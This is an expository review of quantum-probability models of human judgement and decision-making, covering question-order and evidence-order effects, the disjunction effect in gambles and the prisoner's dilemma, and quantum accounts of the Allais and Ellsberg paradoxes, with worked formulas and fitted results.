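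Kang's own data come from a pilot test on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model's answers were nearly certain in 17 of the 18 question pairs it was asked directly, so they varied too little to infer from the equality how the model produced them.

### Evidence heard in different orders

The order of evidence affects judgements, as the order of questions does. In a 1998 study by Bergus and colleagues, physicians estimated the probability that a woman had a urinary tract infection. Her history and examination suggested an infection, but her laboratory results were evidence against one. Physicians who saw the laboratory results last gave a final estimate of about 51%, while those who saw them first gave about 59%. Both groups had seen the same evidence, so a single classical probability function would give the same final estimate for both.

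Trueblood and Busemeyer found a similar pattern with 291 students acting as jurors. The students read about criminal cases and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty as they received evidence from the prosecution and the defence. The evidence could be strong or weak, and the design had 12 order conditions. The evidence presented last tended to have more influence.

Busemeyer and colleagues use these judgements to test the 2011 model numerically. The state vector has four amplitudes, one for each combination of whether the defendant is guilty or innocent and whether the evidence favours guilt or innocence. The model describes this vector using three sets of axes, one each for the juror's own view before hearing either side, the prosecution's view and the defence's view.

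When the prosecution presents its case, the juror switches from the first set of axes to the prosecution's, where the same beliefs have different amplitudes. The juror then updates the state vector by Lüders' rule, and the squared amplitudes on the "guilty" combinations give the judged probability of guilt. To consider the defence, the juror switches axes again and repeats the process. Because the viewpoints are incompatible, each projection partly undoes the last, and the final judgement depends on which side the juror hears first.

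The competing model was a version of anchoring and adjustment in which each new judgement is a weighted average of the previous judgement and the latest evidence. Both models had four adjustable parameters. The sum of squared errors over the 12 conditions was .0058 for the quantum model and .0704 for the averaging model, which correspond to typical errors of about 2 and almost 8 percentage points respectively.

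The gap is large, and the number of parameters cannot explain it. But models with equal numbers of parameters can differ in how many patterns they can fit, and the researchers also had to decide how to build the viewpoints. The result favours the quantum model over one particular averaging rule. It is weaker evidence than the survey result in one respect, because the researchers had to fit the model to the judgements before they could compare the two.

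The order effect may also depend on how people respond. Qiao and Lagnado varied whether people judged guilt after each piece of evidence or only at the end. In their first study, with 159 participants, the latest evidence had more influence when people responded step by step, but order made no difference when they gave a single judgement at the end. The juror model attributes the order effect to the evidence and the change of viewpoint. Both occur in either case, so the model needs a further assumption to explain why the effect disappears. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues use a population sample to study order effects together with "evaluation bias", their term for a bias that comes from making a judgement rather than just taking in the information.

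### Reciprocity in the simplest models

The QQ equality restricts only the total share of people who give different answers to the two questions. If the model represents each answer by a single line, it restricts far more. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) works out the consequences for a pair of yes-or-no questions.

Reciprocity, as in the planar example, makes the chance of "yes" to B after "yes" to A equal to the chance of "yes" to A after "yes" to B. The "no" lines are perpendicular to the "yes" lines, so the two "no" answers are the same angle apart as the two "yes" answers. Hence

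P(yes to B after yes to A) = P(yes to A after yes to B) = P(no to B after no to A) = P(no to A after no to B)

The four probabilities of a different second answer must also be equal, and each is 1 minus this number. One angle therefore fixes all eight conditional probabilities. The QQ equality follows, because if the chance of changing answer is the same after every first answer, it is also the same in both orders. However, data can satisfy the QQ equality and still violate reciprocity.

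The Clinton and Gore poll does exactly that. Wang and Busemeyer's figures give these conditional probabilities:

| Second answer, given the first | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" to Gore after "yes" to Clinton | 0.92 |
| "Yes" to Clinton after "yes" to Gore | 0.74 |
| "No" to Gore after "no" to Clinton | 0.62 |
| "No" to Clinton after "no" to Gore | 0.89 |

A model with one line for each answer would make all four equal. They differ because more people trusted Gore than Clinton. Nearly everyone who trusted Clinton also trusted Gore, but many who trusted Gore did not trust Clinton.

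Boyer-Kassem and his co-authors conclude that the simplest models cannot account for such data. The natural reply is to use planes or larger subspaces, which need not obey reciprocity and which Wang and Busemeyer's model allows. The derivation of the QQ equality still holds for these subspaces. The violation refutes the two-dimensional diagram that researchers commonly use to explain the theory, including Wang and Busemeyer's own illustration with Clinton and Gore.

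Larger subspaces make the theory harder to test, though. Each of the two question orders yields four shares that add up to 1, so a complete data set contains six independent numbers, which the QQ equality reduces to five. Kang lists it as an open problem to determine which patterns of conditional answers a model based on projections can reproduce. Wang and Busemeyer proposed a strong test with three questions, in which the similarity of A to B and of B to C would predict the similarity of A to C. But that prediction relies on a two-dimensional model, which is already ruled out for data like the Clinton poll because they violate reciprocity.

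### Testing the conjunction model with yes-or-no questions

The same three researchers then turned to the conjunction fallacy. In the 2011 model, people judge "feminist and bank teller" by silently answering one question and then the other. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* describes experiments in which participants explicitly answered both questions, "Is Linda a feminist?" and "Is Linda a bank teller?", in one order or the other. Riccardo Franco had pointed out in 2009 that nobody had collected such data for conjunction problems.

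The design allows three tests. Reciprocity applies only to the simplest models. The other two apply to models of any size, which require the QQ equality to hold and an order effect to occur wherever there is a conjunction fallacy. The researchers used Linda and three other characters, tried both questionnaires and computers, and paid participants in some versions but not others. They found results that conflicted with the models' predictions and concluded that this quantum account of the fallacy fails.

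Larger subspaces can reconcile the model with a failure of reciprocity, but not with a missing order effect or a violation of the QQ equality. A defender could still argue that people treat separate questions differently from the two halves of one statement. Busemeyer and colleagues suppose that people return to the story before each new judgement. If participants did this between the two questions, the order would not matter, even though it matters when they think about a conjunction. The model would then be consistent with a missing order effect, but the steps it assumes people take silently would no longer be tied to anything an experimenter can observe. Yes-or-no answers also differ from probability ratings, so a model that fails a test with one does not necessarily fail with the other.

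### Answers that people repeat

A further objection concerns repeated questions. Someone who says that Clinton is honest, and then answers a question about Gore, will usually say again that Clinton is honest. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, 2014) shows that standard quantum theory cannot account for this kind of repetition and order effects together.

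The planar example shows the difficulty. Suppose a person answers that Linda is a feminist, then answers the question about her job, and then hears the feminism question again. A "yes" about the job has probability 0.413 and leaves a 0.413 chance of repeating "feminist". A "no" has probability 0.587 and leaves a 0.587 chance. Overall,

P(feminist again) = 0.413² + 0.587² = 0.515

so almost half the people who called Linda a feminist would now deny it.

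Adding dimensions does not let the model combine an order effect with certain repetition. Suppose that people who have said "yes" to A and then "yes" to B always say "yes" to A again. Then the vector BAψ must lie in the "yes to A" subspace, so projecting it onto that subspace leaves it unchanged. If this holds for every state vector ψ, ABA = BA. Because projectors are symmetric, reversing the order of each product gives ABA = AB. Therefore AB = BA, which means the questions are compatible and there is no order effect.

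One response is to deny that people always give the same answer when a question is repeated. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) asked 325 participants about 12 sets of issues for which earlier work had found order effects. Participants answered a question on one issue, then a question on another, and then the first question again. The quantum model predicts that the second issue makes the answer to the first uncertain, and they report that their findings supported this prediction.

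Quantum models predict such changes of mind, but other accounts allow them too. A person with a weak opinion may waver, and a classical model with randomness in each answer also predicts that people will sometimes contradict themselves. The stronger claim would be that considering the second issue changes the first opinion by the amount that the order effects imply.

However, many people do repeat their earlier answers, if only because they remember them. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) adds a memory to the model and distinguishes respondents who work out the answer afresh each time from those who think about each question once and copy their earlier answer when the question is repeated, to save effort or appear consistent. Nobody has an answer to copy for the first two questions, so the probabilities are the same as in the original model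 and the QQ equality still holds.

The other response is to change the theory of measurement. A projector determines both the probability of an answer and the state that follows. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, use quantum instruments, a more general tool from physics that specifies the probability of each answer and, as a separate choice, how giving that answer changes the state. The change can preserve what a person needs to repeat an earlier answer while still affecting answers to new questions. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) credits Ozawa and Khrennikov with proving that instruments can reproduce order effects, repeated answers and the QQ equality together.

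This removes the contradiction, but classical models can also combine order effects with memory, so the result does not favour quantum theory. The equality is also no longer guaranteed. Every model based on projections must satisfy it, but Kang cites work by Lebedev and Khrennikov showing that more general quantum measurements can violate it. A modeller who uses instruments therefore has to select ones that satisfy the equality, much as Kellen and colleagues had to select suitable repeat-choice models.

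## Quantum and Markov models of the disjunction effect

In the quantum model of judgement, interference comes from considering two questions one after the other. In the two-stage gamble and the prisoner's dilemma, people make a single choice, so Pothos and Busemeyer instead based their 2009 model on the quantum equation for how a state vector changes over time. They treat this change as the thinking that leads to a decision. They also built a Markov model, a classical version with the same parts, in which probabilities flow between states of mind at fixed rates.

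### Four combinations of belief and intention

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can expect the other to defect or to cooperate, and can intend to do either. Each of the four combinations has its own axis and amplitude. The starting amplitudes depend on what the player knows:

| The player knows | Expects defection, will defect | Expects defection, will cooperate | Expects cooperation, will defect | Expects cooperation, will cooperate |
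|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other defected | 1/√2 | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 |
| The other cooperated | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 | 1/√2 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Markov model starts from the squares of these numbers, which are ordinary probabilities. In both models, the player initially favours neither action, and two influences then act at the same time.

The first influence is the payoffs. The parameter μ measures how much a player gains by defecting. With the example payoffs, defecting earns 5 more against either move, so μ is the same for both expectations. In the quantum model, the payoffs act on the two intentions through a matrix with rows (μ, 1) and (1, −μ), divided by √(1 + μ²). At the decision time that Pothos and Busemeyer use, this influence alone would give

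P(defect) = 1/2 + μ/(1 + μ²)

In the Markov model, a player's intention switches from cooperation to defection at rate μ and back at rate 1, so the probability of defecting starts at 1/2 and approaches μ/(1 + μ).

The second influence, with strength γ, represents cognitive dissonance and is meant to align expectations and intentions. In the gamble version, people who plan to play come to believe they won the first round, and people who plan to stop come to believe they lost it.

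Adding the two influences gives a matrix H for the quantum model and K for the Markov model. Schrödinger's equation governs the state vector ψ, and its classical counterpart governs the list of probabilities p:

dψ/dt = −iHψ, so that ψ(t) = e^(−iHt) ψ(0)

dp/dt = Kp, so that p(t) = e^(Kt) p(0)

Here i is the square root of −1. The first equation keeps the vector at length 1, and the second keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

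### Why the Markov model fails

Let p₁ be the Markov starting state when the other player has defected and p₂ the one when the other has cooperated. A player who knows neither starts halfway between them, at ½p₁ + ½p₂. Applying e^(Kt) to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and then adding:

e^(Kt)(½p₁ + ½p₂) = ½e^(Kt)p₁ + ½e^(Kt)p₂

The probability of defecting is the sum of two entries in this list, so in the unknown condition it is the average of its values in the two known conditions. If players start with unequal expectations, it is a weighted average, which still lies between the two known rates. The proof holds for every μ, γ, decision time and matrix K, provided K is the same in all three conditions.

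Amplitudes add in the same way, but the quantum model squares them afterwards. Let a₁ and a₂ be the parts of the two final state vectors that lie on the "will defect" axes. Then

P(defect, unknown) = ½‖a₁ + a₂‖² = ½‖a₁‖² + ½‖a₂‖² + interference

Without γ, players never change their expectations, so the vector a₁ stays on the axes for expecting defection and a₂ stays on the axes for expecting cooperation. These axes are perpendicular, so the interference term is zero. With γ, players who started with different expectations can reach the same combination of expectation and action, where their amplitudes can cancel.

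Expectation and intention are compatible questions here, since both use the same four axes. In the Linda model, the two questions had to be incompatible. Pothos and Busemeyer rejected incompatible questions for this model. With one line for each answer, the chance of defecting when expecting cooperation would have to equal the chance of cooperating when expecting defection, but in the data they averaged, these figures are 66% and 16%. Because the questions are compatible, the interference comes entirely from how the state changes over time, not from the order of the questions.

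### The fits and the assumed decision time

Pothos and Busemeyer fitted μ and γ separately for each task:

| | First known condition | Second known condition | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing again (win, loss), observed | .69 | .59 | .36 |
| Model, μ = .59, γ = 1.74 | .68 | .58 | .37 |
| Defecting (other defected, other cooperated), observed | .84 | .66 | .55 |
| Model, μ = .51, γ = 2.09 | .81 | .65 | .57 |

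These fits are close, but each uses two adjustable parameters to fit three proportions. The gamble figures come from the 1992 experiment, which later researchers mostly failed to replicate. The defection figures are averages over four studies, in which defection rates against a known cooperator ranged from 32% to 84%. In one of the four, Croson's, players guessed the other player's move instead of being told it.

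The model also needs a decision time, because its probabilities rise and fall indefinitely. Pothos and Busemeyer chose the moment when the payoff influence alone would first reach its peak, which they equate with about two seconds. They argue that people in simple, paid tasks decide as soon as one option looks better. The choice matters a great deal. With the fitted values for the prisoner's dilemma, the equations give these defection rates at other times:

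| Decision time | Other defected | Other cooperated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the assumed time | 34% | 76% | 52% |
| The assumed time | 81% | 65% | 57% |
| One and a half times | 84% | 81% | 79% |
| Twice | 54% | 59% | 44% |

When Pothos and Busemeyer instead spread decisions over the period from half to twice the assumed time, and refitted the parameters, they obtained .77, .64 and .58. The overall pattern can therefore hold even if people decide at different speeds. But the model still predicts that, when decisions are fast, players who know the other has defected will be the *least* likely to defect. Broekaert and colleagues note that no earlier work on the disjunction effect had looked at response times, and they did not record them either.

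The equations also give the probability of each combination at the moment of decision, which shows where the cancellation happens:

| Final combination | Average of the two known conditions | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Expects defection, defects | 27% | 46% |
| Expects cooperation, defects | 46% | 11% |
| Expects defection, cooperates | 23% | 36% |
| Expects cooperation, cooperates | 4% | 8% |

Nearly all the cancellation affects players who expect cooperation but defect, as dissonance would suggest, but the rest of the table does not fit that account. In the unknown condition, the fitted model has 82% of cooperators and 81% of defectors expecting the other player to defect. Cooperators are therefore no more hopeful about the other player than defectors are, although γ was supposed to make them so.

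The reason is that the effect of γ is cyclical. If γ were the only influence, a value of 1 would match every player's expectation to their intention by the assumed decision time. The fitted value of 2.09 would carry the process past that point and almost back to its starting state. The model also implies that a player who has just learned that the other defected has a 39% chance of expecting cooperation two seconds later. An experimenter could check this by asking players what they expect. Until someone does, the close fit supports the arithmetic of interference more than it supports cognitive dissonance as the cause.

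### Larger comparisons

Broekaert and colleagues tested the models on much more data. Their second experiment had five stakes, three conditions and two question orders, which gave 30 proportions. They fitted a quantum model, a Markov model and a logistic model to these proportions, separately for the more cautious participants and for those who had accepted every single-stage gamble. The logistic model converts a gamble's attractiveness directly into a probability of playing, without describing any process over time.

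Each model has nine parameters. In the quantum and Markov models, four set how attractive playing is after a win and after a loss, and how this changes with the stakes. A fifth sets how strongly people respond to that attractiveness, and a sixth mixes the two beliefs. Two more allow for people not fully absorbing the stated result because they see so many different results. The last accounts for experience carried over from the first block of questions to the second. The logistic model has the same first five parameters and uses the other four to weight the attractiveness of playing after a win against that of playing after a loss.

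They measured the misfit with a statistic called G. An observed proportion o and a predicted proportion e, from N people, contribute

2N[o ln(o/e) + (1 − o) ln((1 − o)/(1 − e))]

which is zero when the two are equal. Lower totals are better:

| Model | Less cautious | More cautious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 62.2 | 61.0 | 123.2 |
| Markov | 68.1 | 52.8 | 120.9 |
| Quantum | 22.9 | 24.2 | 47.0 |

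As a rough guide, a correct model with nine fitted parameters would score about 21 in each group if all the answers were independent. Of the three models, only the quantum model comes close. This is much stronger evidence than the 2009 fits, because the same nine parameters have to fit changes in stakes and question order as well as the three conditions.

However, the quantum model's advantage is about as large among the less cautious participants, who showed neither a reliable disjunction effect nor its reverse. Much of the advantage must therefore come from fitting other features of the data, such as how choices change with the stakes. The models also differ in more than their rules of probability, since only the quantum model allows the payoff influence to be negative. In the Markov model, the carry-over parameter weights the two starting states, while in the quantum model it sets the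 phase between them, which adds a second source of interference.

Both classical models also have to place the unknown condition between the two known ones, because neither has a term that makes a gamble more or less attractive when the previous gamble's result is unknown. Broekaert and colleagues considered a classical theory that allows such a change, Tversky and Shafir's calculation from prospect theory, but rejected it without fitting it because it wrongly predicts the effect of larger stakes. The comparison therefore shows that the quantum model outperforms two classical models that could not have produced the pattern, but leaves open how it would perform against a classical model that could produce it.

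Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin (2015) compared a quantum model with a classical one on a related task. People planned whether to take a second gamble if they won the first and if they lost it, then made a final decision after seeing the first result. Plans and final decisions often differed. The classical model was a utility model in which seeing the result changes a person's reference point, so it also allowed for changed preferences. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises models flexible enough to fit many possible patterns, favoured the quantum model. This is only indirect evidence about the disjunction effect, because someone planning for a win is thinking about a specific result, while someone in the unknown condition may not be thinking about either result.

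A test on new data gave a more mixed result. In *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*, Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) had people watch a stream of evidence, rate a probability, watch more evidence and rate it again. The quantum model predicts that making the first rating will affect the second, and the Markov model predicts that it will not. The researchers fitted both models to data from some time intervals, used the same parameters to predict the results for others, and concluded that an accurate account needs features of both models. The task did not involve the disjunction effect, but this method would suit it well, because a model that overfits one data set will usually predict the next one badly.

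### Models that settle on an answer

The 2009 model oscillates endlessly, which is awkward for a theory of decisions because people usually make up their minds. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo (2016), in *Quantum stochastic walks on networks for decision-making*, object that such a model never reaches a stable answer unless the modeller stops it. They treat the mind as an open system, which in physics is one that interacts with its surroundings and gradually loses its capacity for interference.

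Their model has a parameter α that runs from 0, where the state changes by quantum rules alone, to 1, where it behaves as a classical random walk. A second parameter, λ, sets how sharply people distinguish between payoffs. If the other player defects, and defecting pays 30 while cooperating pays 25, the probability of moving to defection is

30^λ / (30^λ + 25^λ)

This probability is 1/2 when λ is 0 and 0.86 when λ is 10. If the other player cooperates, the payoffs are 85 and 75, and the probability with λ = 10 is 0.78. A third parameter, φ, sets how much of the process goes into revising expectations instead of comparing payoffs. The model settles on one final set of probabilities whenever α is above 0, and the parameters determine how quickly the oscillations die away.

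At α = 1, the final defection rate in the unknown condition is a weighted average of the two payoff-based rates, here 0.86 and 0.78, so it stays in the classical range. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo report that the mixed process can go outside that range and so accounts for the disjunction effect. This removes the need to assume a stopping time but adds a parameter for the mixture. It also changes the explanation, because a process with only one possible end point ends there whatever its starting state. The difference between knowing and not knowing must therefore lie in the process itself, rather than in the starting state as it did in the 2009 model.

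Basieva, Pandey and Khrennikova (2022), in *More Causes Less Effect*, agree that open-system equations can make opinions settle, but add that a classical equation with more parameters and other motives could apparently reproduce the choices too. Oscillation may not be entirely a fault, because average preference strength rose and fell in some experiments that tracked preferences over time. A model with some quantum behaviour can accommodate this pattern more easily than a simple Markov model.

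### Networks and the choice of interference terms

A Bayesian network represents uncertain events as points joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities at each point. In a network for the prisoner's dilemma, an arrow runs from the opponent's move to the player's own. Moreira and Wichert replace the probabilities in such a network with amplitudes. Their model has no equation for change over time, so it doesn't require choosing a decision time.

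With equal chances of either move, Shafir and Tversky's known defection rates of 97% and 84% give a classical average of 90.5%. The network adds an interference term to this figure, and another to the 9.5% for cooperation:

Defect: 0.905 + 2√(0.485 × 0.42) cos θ = 0.905 + 0.903 cos θ

Cooperate: 0.095 + 2√(0.015 × 0.08) cos θ = 0.095 + 0.069 cos θ

With the same angle θ for both, the two results no longer add up to 1, so each has to be divided by their total. Matching the observed 63% then requires cos θ = −0.947. The prediction is very sensitive to cos θ, rising to 74% at −0.90 and falling to 30% at −0.99.

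Widdows, Rani and Pothos (2023) explain in *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* that one can calculate a suitable angle from the two rates when the outcome is known and the rate when it is unknown, but that this becomes unmanageable as problems grow. Three unknown yes-or-no events can combine in eight ways, which gives 28 pairs of combinations that can interfere, and five events give 496 pairs. They also ran small models of this kind on a quantum computer, which shows that the mathematics suits such machines but does not test whether people think this way.

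Moreira and Wichert criticise earlier quantum models for fitting parameters to the outcome they then explain. They instead calculate the angles with a "similarity heuristic", which compares vectors built from the probabilities already in the network. The model therefore does not need the defection rate in the unknown condition as an input. They report accurate predictions for several studies of the prisoner's dilemma and the gamble. Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette also avoid this fitting, but they use a general rule for the average size of interference.

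A fixed rule is an improvement because data can prove it wrong. But Moreira and Wichert tested theirs on the same experiments that motivated it, nearly all of which had a low rate in the unknown condition. A fairer test would include results such as the excess of playing that Broekaert and colleagues found when people answered the unknown questions first. The claim that the network can handle larger problems is also untested on the disjunction effect. Moreira and Wichert found no experiments showing violations of the sure-thing principle in more complex decisions, and they suspect that such violations become rarer as complexity increases.

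### If not knowing changes what people prefer

The proof against Markov models assumes the same rates of change in all three conditions. Pothos and Busemeyer relaxed this assumption in one way, by including γ only when the other player's move is unknown. The defection rate in the unknown condition still falls between the rates in the two known conditions, because γ in the Markov model changes what people expect without directly changing what they intend to do. They therefore call their tests of the Markov model very robust.

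Pothos and Busemeyer did not let μ, the pull of the payoffs, change with what a player knew. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens argue that it should be expected to change, since learning a result can give someone a good reason to choose differently. A Markov model in which μ can change fits the data. Given enough time, its defection rate approaches μ/(1 + μ), so μ values of 5.25, 1.94 and 1.22 give the observed rates of 84%, 66% and 55%.

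That fit is very weak evidence by itself, because three free parameters can match any three proportions. The quantum model fits almost as well with two parameters, μ and γ, which stay the same in every condition, so the data could have contradicted it. Its advantage is smaller than this count suggests, though, because the choice of decision time is in effect a third parameter. A classical model would be better supported if a psychological theory predicted how μ should change.

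A theory of this kind might explain Hristova and Grinberg's finding that round payoffs weaken the disjunction effect in the prisoner's dilemma. If people feel the advantage of defecting less strongly when they have to take in a complicated table, μ should fall in the unknown condition, and fall less when the payoffs are round. The 2009 quantum model does not explain why the effect shrinks, because its μ depends only on the differences between payoffs, which were similar for the round and the awkward numbers.

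## Quantum models of the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes

The 2011 judgement model does not address the Allais choices, where people know every probability and only have to decide what each gamble is worth. A quantum account of these choices needs a theory of value. *Projective Expected Utility* (La Mura, 2008) proposed one that keeps much of the structure of expected utility but uses the square roots of probabilities.

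### Projective expected utility

La Mura represents a gamble as a vector x with one component for each outcome, equal to the square root of that outcome's probability. An 80% chance of $4,000, and otherwise nothing, becomes (√0.8, √0.2) = (0.894, 0.447). The value of the gamble is

u(x) = x′Ux

where x′ is the same vector written as a row and U is a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each outcome. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, this multiplies out to

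u = pU₁₁ + (1 − p)U₂₂ + 2√(p(1 − p)) U₁₂

The first two terms are ordinary expected utility, with the diagonal entries U₁₁ and U₂₂ as the utilities of the outcomes. The third term, which expected utility lacks, contains the off-diagonal entry U₁₂. This entry is the value of a 50–50 gamble between the two outcomes minus the average of their utilities. If every off-diagonal entry is zero, the model reduces to expected utility.

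La Mura derives the formula from conditions on preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for expected utility. The person must rank all gambles consistently and satisfy three axioms. The first, which La Mura names after Born's rule, requires some set of perpendicular axes such that the person is indifferent between any two gambles with the same squared projections onto them. La Mura calls these squared projections the gamble's risk profile. The second requires the person's ranking of risk profiles to be continuous, and the third requires it to satisfy the independence axiom. La Mura proves that the three axioms hold if and only if some symmetric matrix U reproduces the person's ranking through x′Ux.

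The independence axiom therefore still holds, but for risk profiles instead of gambles. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the axes are the prizes. La Mura allows them to tilt, arguing that people may care about consequences the experimenter cannot see, such as how a gamble fits with the other risks they face. When the axes are tilted, mixing two gambles with a third does not mix their risk profiles in the same proportion, so preferences between gambles can violate independence.

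### How the matrix produces the Allais pattern

In the common-ratio problem, most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the utilities are the amounts in thousands of dollars (0, 3 and 4), each off-diagonal entry linking a prize with zero is −0.5, and the entry linking the two prizes is 0.

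| Gamble | Expected utility | Extra term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3.2 | −√(0.8 × 0.2) = −0.4 | 2.8 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.75 | −√(0.25 × 0.75) = −0.433 | 0.317 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.8 | −√(0.2 × 0.8) = −0.4 | 0.400 |

The order reverses because the extra term depends on how evenly the probability is split between a prize and nothing. The $4,000 gamble has an 80–20 split in one problem and a 20–80 split in the other, so its penalty is 0.4 in both. The $3,000 option has no penalty when it is certain, but it has the largest penalty of any option when its chance falls to 25%.

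La Mura's own solution has the same form. It assigns utilities of 13 to $4,000 and 10 to $3,000, and its matrix has entries of −1 linking each prize with zero. The certain $3,000 is then worth 10, and the $4,000 gamble is worth 9.6. When the probabilities are divided by four, the $3,000 gamble is worth 1.634 and the $4,000 gamble is worth 1.8. La Mura describes the matrix as "a slight aversion to the risk of obtaining no gain".

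The same method reproduces the choices in Allais's original problem. The utilities are 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, as in the earlier illustration of probability weighting, and the entries linking each prize with zero are −0.05. The certain million (option A) is then worth 1 and option B is worth 0.997, so the person chooses A. In the second problem, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.079 and the 10% chance of $5 million (option D) is worth 0.090, so the person chooses D.

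### A free chance that is worth less than nothing

A problem with the penalty is that it can make a small chance of winning worth less than nothing. In the first illustration, a probability p of winning $4,000 is worth 4p − √(p(1 − p)), which is negative whenever p is below 1/17. A 1% chance is worth 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, so someone with these preferences would turn down a free ticket offering it, even though they could not lose money.

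La Mura's own matrix has the same problem for any chance of $4,000 below 4/173, or about 2.3%. In the example with Allais's prizes, the person would refuse a free 1-in-200 chance of a million dollars. People pay for lottery tickets with far worse odds, and probability weighting errs in the opposite direction by exaggerating small chances.

Changing the numbers in the matrix does not fix this problem. When p is very small, √p is much larger than p, so the extra term outweighs the ordinary gain from a small chance of something better. If the off-diagonal entry is negative, adding that chance to the worse outcome lowers its value. If the entry is positive, an almost certain prize is worth more than the same prize for certain. Only an entry of zero avoids both results, but if every off-diagonal entry is zero, the model reduces to expected utility and cannot produce the Allais pattern.

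This is because tilting the axes moves the worst point on the person's scale away from "nothing for certain". With the first illustration's numbers and only $4,000 or nothing at stake, the worst gamble available is a 1.5% chance of $4,000.

La Mura's extended version allows more subjective consequences than there are prizes, but it still values every gamble with known probabilities by x′Ux, so the problem remains. La Mura also notes that the theory works with complex amplitudes. These multiply the extra term by the cosine of an angle, which changes nothing if the angle is fixed. Letting the angle vary from gamble to gamble could remove the problem, but without a rule for choosing it, the model could fit almost any set of choices.

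Rank-dependent utility produces the same Allais choices without this flaw. Its weighting function always rises with the probability, so a better chance of a prize is never worth less. This weakens the case for accepting the flaw in a model meant only for moderate chances.

### Ellsberg's urn

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg published a different challenge to expected utility in 1961. An urn contains 300 balls, of which 100 are red and 200 are green or blue in an unknown proportion. People first choose between a bet on drawing a red ball and a bet on drawing a green one. They then choose between a bet on drawing a ball that is not red and a bet on drawing one that is not green. Many prefer red in the first choice and "not red" in the second.

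Each choice seems sensible, because the person picks the bet whose chances they know: 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "not red". But if a winning bet always pays the same, preferring red to green means P(red) > P(green), while preferring "not red" to "not green" means

P(green) + P(blue) > P(red) + P(blue)

and therefore P(green) > P(red). No single probability function allows both. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, since the two choices differ only in whether a blue ball wins. Economists call the preference for known chances ambiguity aversion.

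Unlike the Allais paradox, the Ellsberg paradox involves the probabilities people assign as well as how they value gambles. But their choices show that their beliefs are incoherent only if we assume they choose by expected utility. Someone could think green and red equally likely but dislike betting on a color whose proportion is unknown.

La Mura models the urn by supposing that the person considers two possibilities equally likely: the 200 other balls are all green, or they are all blue. Winning has utility 1, losing has utility 0, and the off-diagonal entry is α. A known chance of 1/3 is a single vector, worth

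1/3 + 2α√(1/3 × 2/3) = 1/3 + 0.943α

The bet on green is an even mixture of two vectors, a 2/3 chance of winning and a certain loss. The person values each one separately and averages the results:

½(2/3 + 0.943α) + ½(0) = 1/3 + 0.471α

The certain loss has no extra term, so the unknown urn gets only half of the bonus. The same calculation gives a value of 2/3 + 0.943α for "not red" and 2/3 + 0.471α for "not green". Any positive α therefore produces both of Ellsberg's preferences, and a negative α reverses them.

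This is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Allais. La Mura's Allais matrix has *negative* entries between winning and nothing, so a person who used it on Ellsberg's urn would bet on green. If the entry is the same for both prizes, the common-ratio pattern requires a negative entry and ambiguity aversion requires a positive one. Giving the larger prize a sufficiently larger positive entry can produce both patterns, but a person with those entries would sometimes prefer a near-certain chance of a prize to the same prize for certain. With α = 0.1, for example, a 97% chance of winning is worth 1.004 and a certain win is worth 1.

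In *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, Reinhard Blutner and Peter beim Graben also relate the difference between risk and ignorance to the difference between a pure state, which is a single state vector, and a mixture of several. They suggest this could improve on a modified prospect theory from the 1990s, which replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up the way probabilities do. Weights of 1/3 for red, 0 for green, 2/3 for "green or blue" and 1/3 for "red or blue" reproduce Ellsberg's choices, but Blutner and beim Graben object that there is no independent reason to choose these numbers. The same objection applies to La Mura's α, because its sign comes from the choices it is meant to explain.

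### Changing the state between choices

The Brussels group and its collaborators in Leicester explain people's choices about the urn differently. In *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Pisano and Sozzo (2020) use an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black. People choose first between bets on red and black, and then between bets on "red or yellow" and "yellow or black". In the group's own experiment, 82% preferred red in the first choice and 78% preferred "yellow or black" in the second.

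In this model the state vector represents the urn as the questionnaire describes it, and the squared amplitudes are the chances of the three colours. They start out equal. Thinking about a pair of bets changes the state, and the change can be different for each pair:

| | Red | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Choosing between red and black | 0.333 | 0.622 | 0.045 |
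| Choosing between "red or yellow" and "yellow or black" | 0.333 | 0.045 | 0.622 |

The person then picks the bet with the higher expected utility, choosing red over black (0.333 versus 0.045) and "yellow or black" over "red or yellow" (0.667 versus 0.378). In both cases the person has become pessimistic about the colour that would make the ambiguous bet win.

But each row is an ordinary probability function. A classical model in which people revise their beliefs pessimistically before each choice gives the same numbers and the same choices, with no interference term. The quantum model also requires the two new states to be at right angles, which fixes the values in the table, and adds a step that turns the preferences into percentages. For that step, Pisano and Sozzo construct a separate projector for each choice, chosen to give 82% and 78%.

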